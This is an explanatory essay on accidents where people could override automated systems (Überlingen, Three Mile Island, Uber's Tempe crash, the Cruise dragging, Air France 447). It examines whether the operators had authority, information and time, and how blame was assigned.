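On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was late to notice and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing received its instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

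*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigation bureau BFU, gives two immediate causes of the collision: the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against their collision avoidance system's instruction. But the crew had no clear rule to follow, because the international regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was also working alone because his employer, Skyguide, had for years allowed one of the two night controllers to rest when traffic was light. He could not see the avoidance systems' instructions, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio only 13 seconds before the collision.

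The avoidance systems had the best information, and there was enough time to follow them, but a controller gave the opposite order. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow the avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators believed there was too much water in the system and cut the flow back within minutes, and part of the reactor core melted. An indicator light had misled them into thinking the valve was shut, when it showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

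The operators did not close off the leak for more than two hours, far more time than any of the pilots had to act. Authority and time were of little use to them without correct information. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the pumps running. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. The simulator experiment with licensed nuclear crews used a similar stuck valve, and those crews had equipment and training improved since 1979.

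### Uber and Cruise: cars that used machine learning

In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data:

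| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause, with no alert to the driver |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
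| 0.02 | The driver began to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

Inconsistent classification is a typical weakness of learned systems, but conventional programming made it much more dangerous here. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent hard braking after false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system because the radars might have interfered with each other. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at 0.7 g as soon as the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 miles per hour.

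Nobody can respond usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash, so the override depended entirely on the driver watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. This driver was streaming a video and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked video footage of the drivers. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

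In San Francisco in October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor crash. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and left her seriously injured.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs but the software had not kept track of her. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise had remote staff, but the car could pull over without their approval, and the manoeuvre was over within seconds. The case is good evidence that a person can sometimes prevent harm by getting out to look. A rule that the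 car must stay where it is after any collision with a person might also have prevented the dragging, but only if the software had recognised that a person was involved.

### Was the override usable?

| Accident | Who could act? | Who had the information needed? | How much time was there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | The crew | The crew, but scattered among misleading signals | Under a minute before the stall |
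| Lion Air 610 | The crew, by cutting the power | Boeing | Minutes, but only seconds to counter each push |
| Überlingen | Both crews and the controller | The avoidance systems | 36 seconds |
| Three Mile Island | The operators | Nobody in the control room at first | About two hours |
| Uber | The safety driver | Anyone watching the road | Two to four seconds |
| Cruise | The car's software | Nobody | Seconds |

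In principle, a person or a safety system could have prevented harm in every accident except Cruise's, where the design left the decision to the car. But nobody in any of the accidents had authority, clear information and ample time all at once. The Uber driver came closest, but only if a person can watch a road attentively for hours with almost nothing to do.

People also have to notice the information they are given. Ong and colleagues describe the 2013 crash of an Asiana airliner in San Francisco, in which the pilots relied on an automatic throttle to maintain their speed. They didn't realise that they had set it wrongly, even though the displays in front of them showed their speed falling.

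The right remedy depends on what failed. A clearer display might have helped at Three Mile Island, whereas the pilots at Überlingen needed a rule about which instruction took priority. Where people have too little time to act, the response has to be automatic, as Bainbridge advised. More human control would have helped in some of these accidents and made others worse.

A regulator can apply the same test before approving a system. It can measure the time between the first noticeable sign of trouble and the last moment when a response would work, then check whether ordinary operators respond in time when they do not expect a failure. This could have exposed the problem with the four-second assumption before the 737 MAX carried passengers.

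### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system they had little control over fails, which protects the company that built it.

The Uber case supports this argument. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and the company's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had broken a clear rule and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job in which inattention was predictable and then removed most of the protection against it.

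Blame can also lead to violence. In 2004, a man whose wife and children had died at Überlingen killed the controller who had been on duty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including three managers, of negligent homicide.

In the Air France case, a court recently moved the blame from the pilots to the companies. In May 2026 an appeal court in Paris convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026)). It held them "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found errors but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026)). Both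 companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the conviction contradicts the acquittal and an earlier decision by investigating judges to drop the case.

A court decides who is legally responsible, while the BEA investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame. The conviction therefore does not show that the BEA was wrong about what the pilots did. The BEA's report also criticised pilot training, the cockpit displays and the whole industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

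One fair way to judge an operator is to ask whether another competent person would probably have done the same. The BEA considered this question for flight 447 and studied 13 earlier incidents in which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings. None of those crews appeared to have followed the official procedure, and other pilots had also doubted the stall warning, which suggests that these errors reflect problems with training and design. But the other crews generally kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents, so the long climb on flight 447 was unusual.

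### What accident reports leave out

All 13 of those aircraft stayed within their safe range of flight. This suggests that crews can usually cope when the autopilot disconnects, although someone who read only the report's account of flight 447 might conclude otherwise. The crash and the 13 incidents do not give a failure rate of 1 in 14, because the BEA chose incidents on which it had enough data, and nobody knows how many others went unreported.

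Three of the other accidents also had a close precedent that ended safely. A crew landed the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio closed off a similar stuck valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power. In 2001, two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the collision avoidance system. Accidents that people avert rarely lead to a long official report, and neither do the many that automation prevents.

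Accident reports cannot show whether people or machines are safer overall. People can cite Überlingen to argue for more automation and the 737 MAX to argue for less. To compare the two, researchers need accident rates for people and machines, like those for driverless taxis. A single accident can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen, or reveal a fault that engineers can fix. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed.

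Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look more obvious than it was at the time. When an accident involves machine learning, they may depend on the company for data. Uber gave the NTSB a detailed record of what its software had detected, but Cruise later admitted to giving federal regulators a false report about its crash.

Better reports of near misses would correct some of this bias. The BEA found that airline crews often described these incidents too vaguely for investigators to recognise their importance at first, and that the cockpit recordings were frequently unavailable by the time investigators did.
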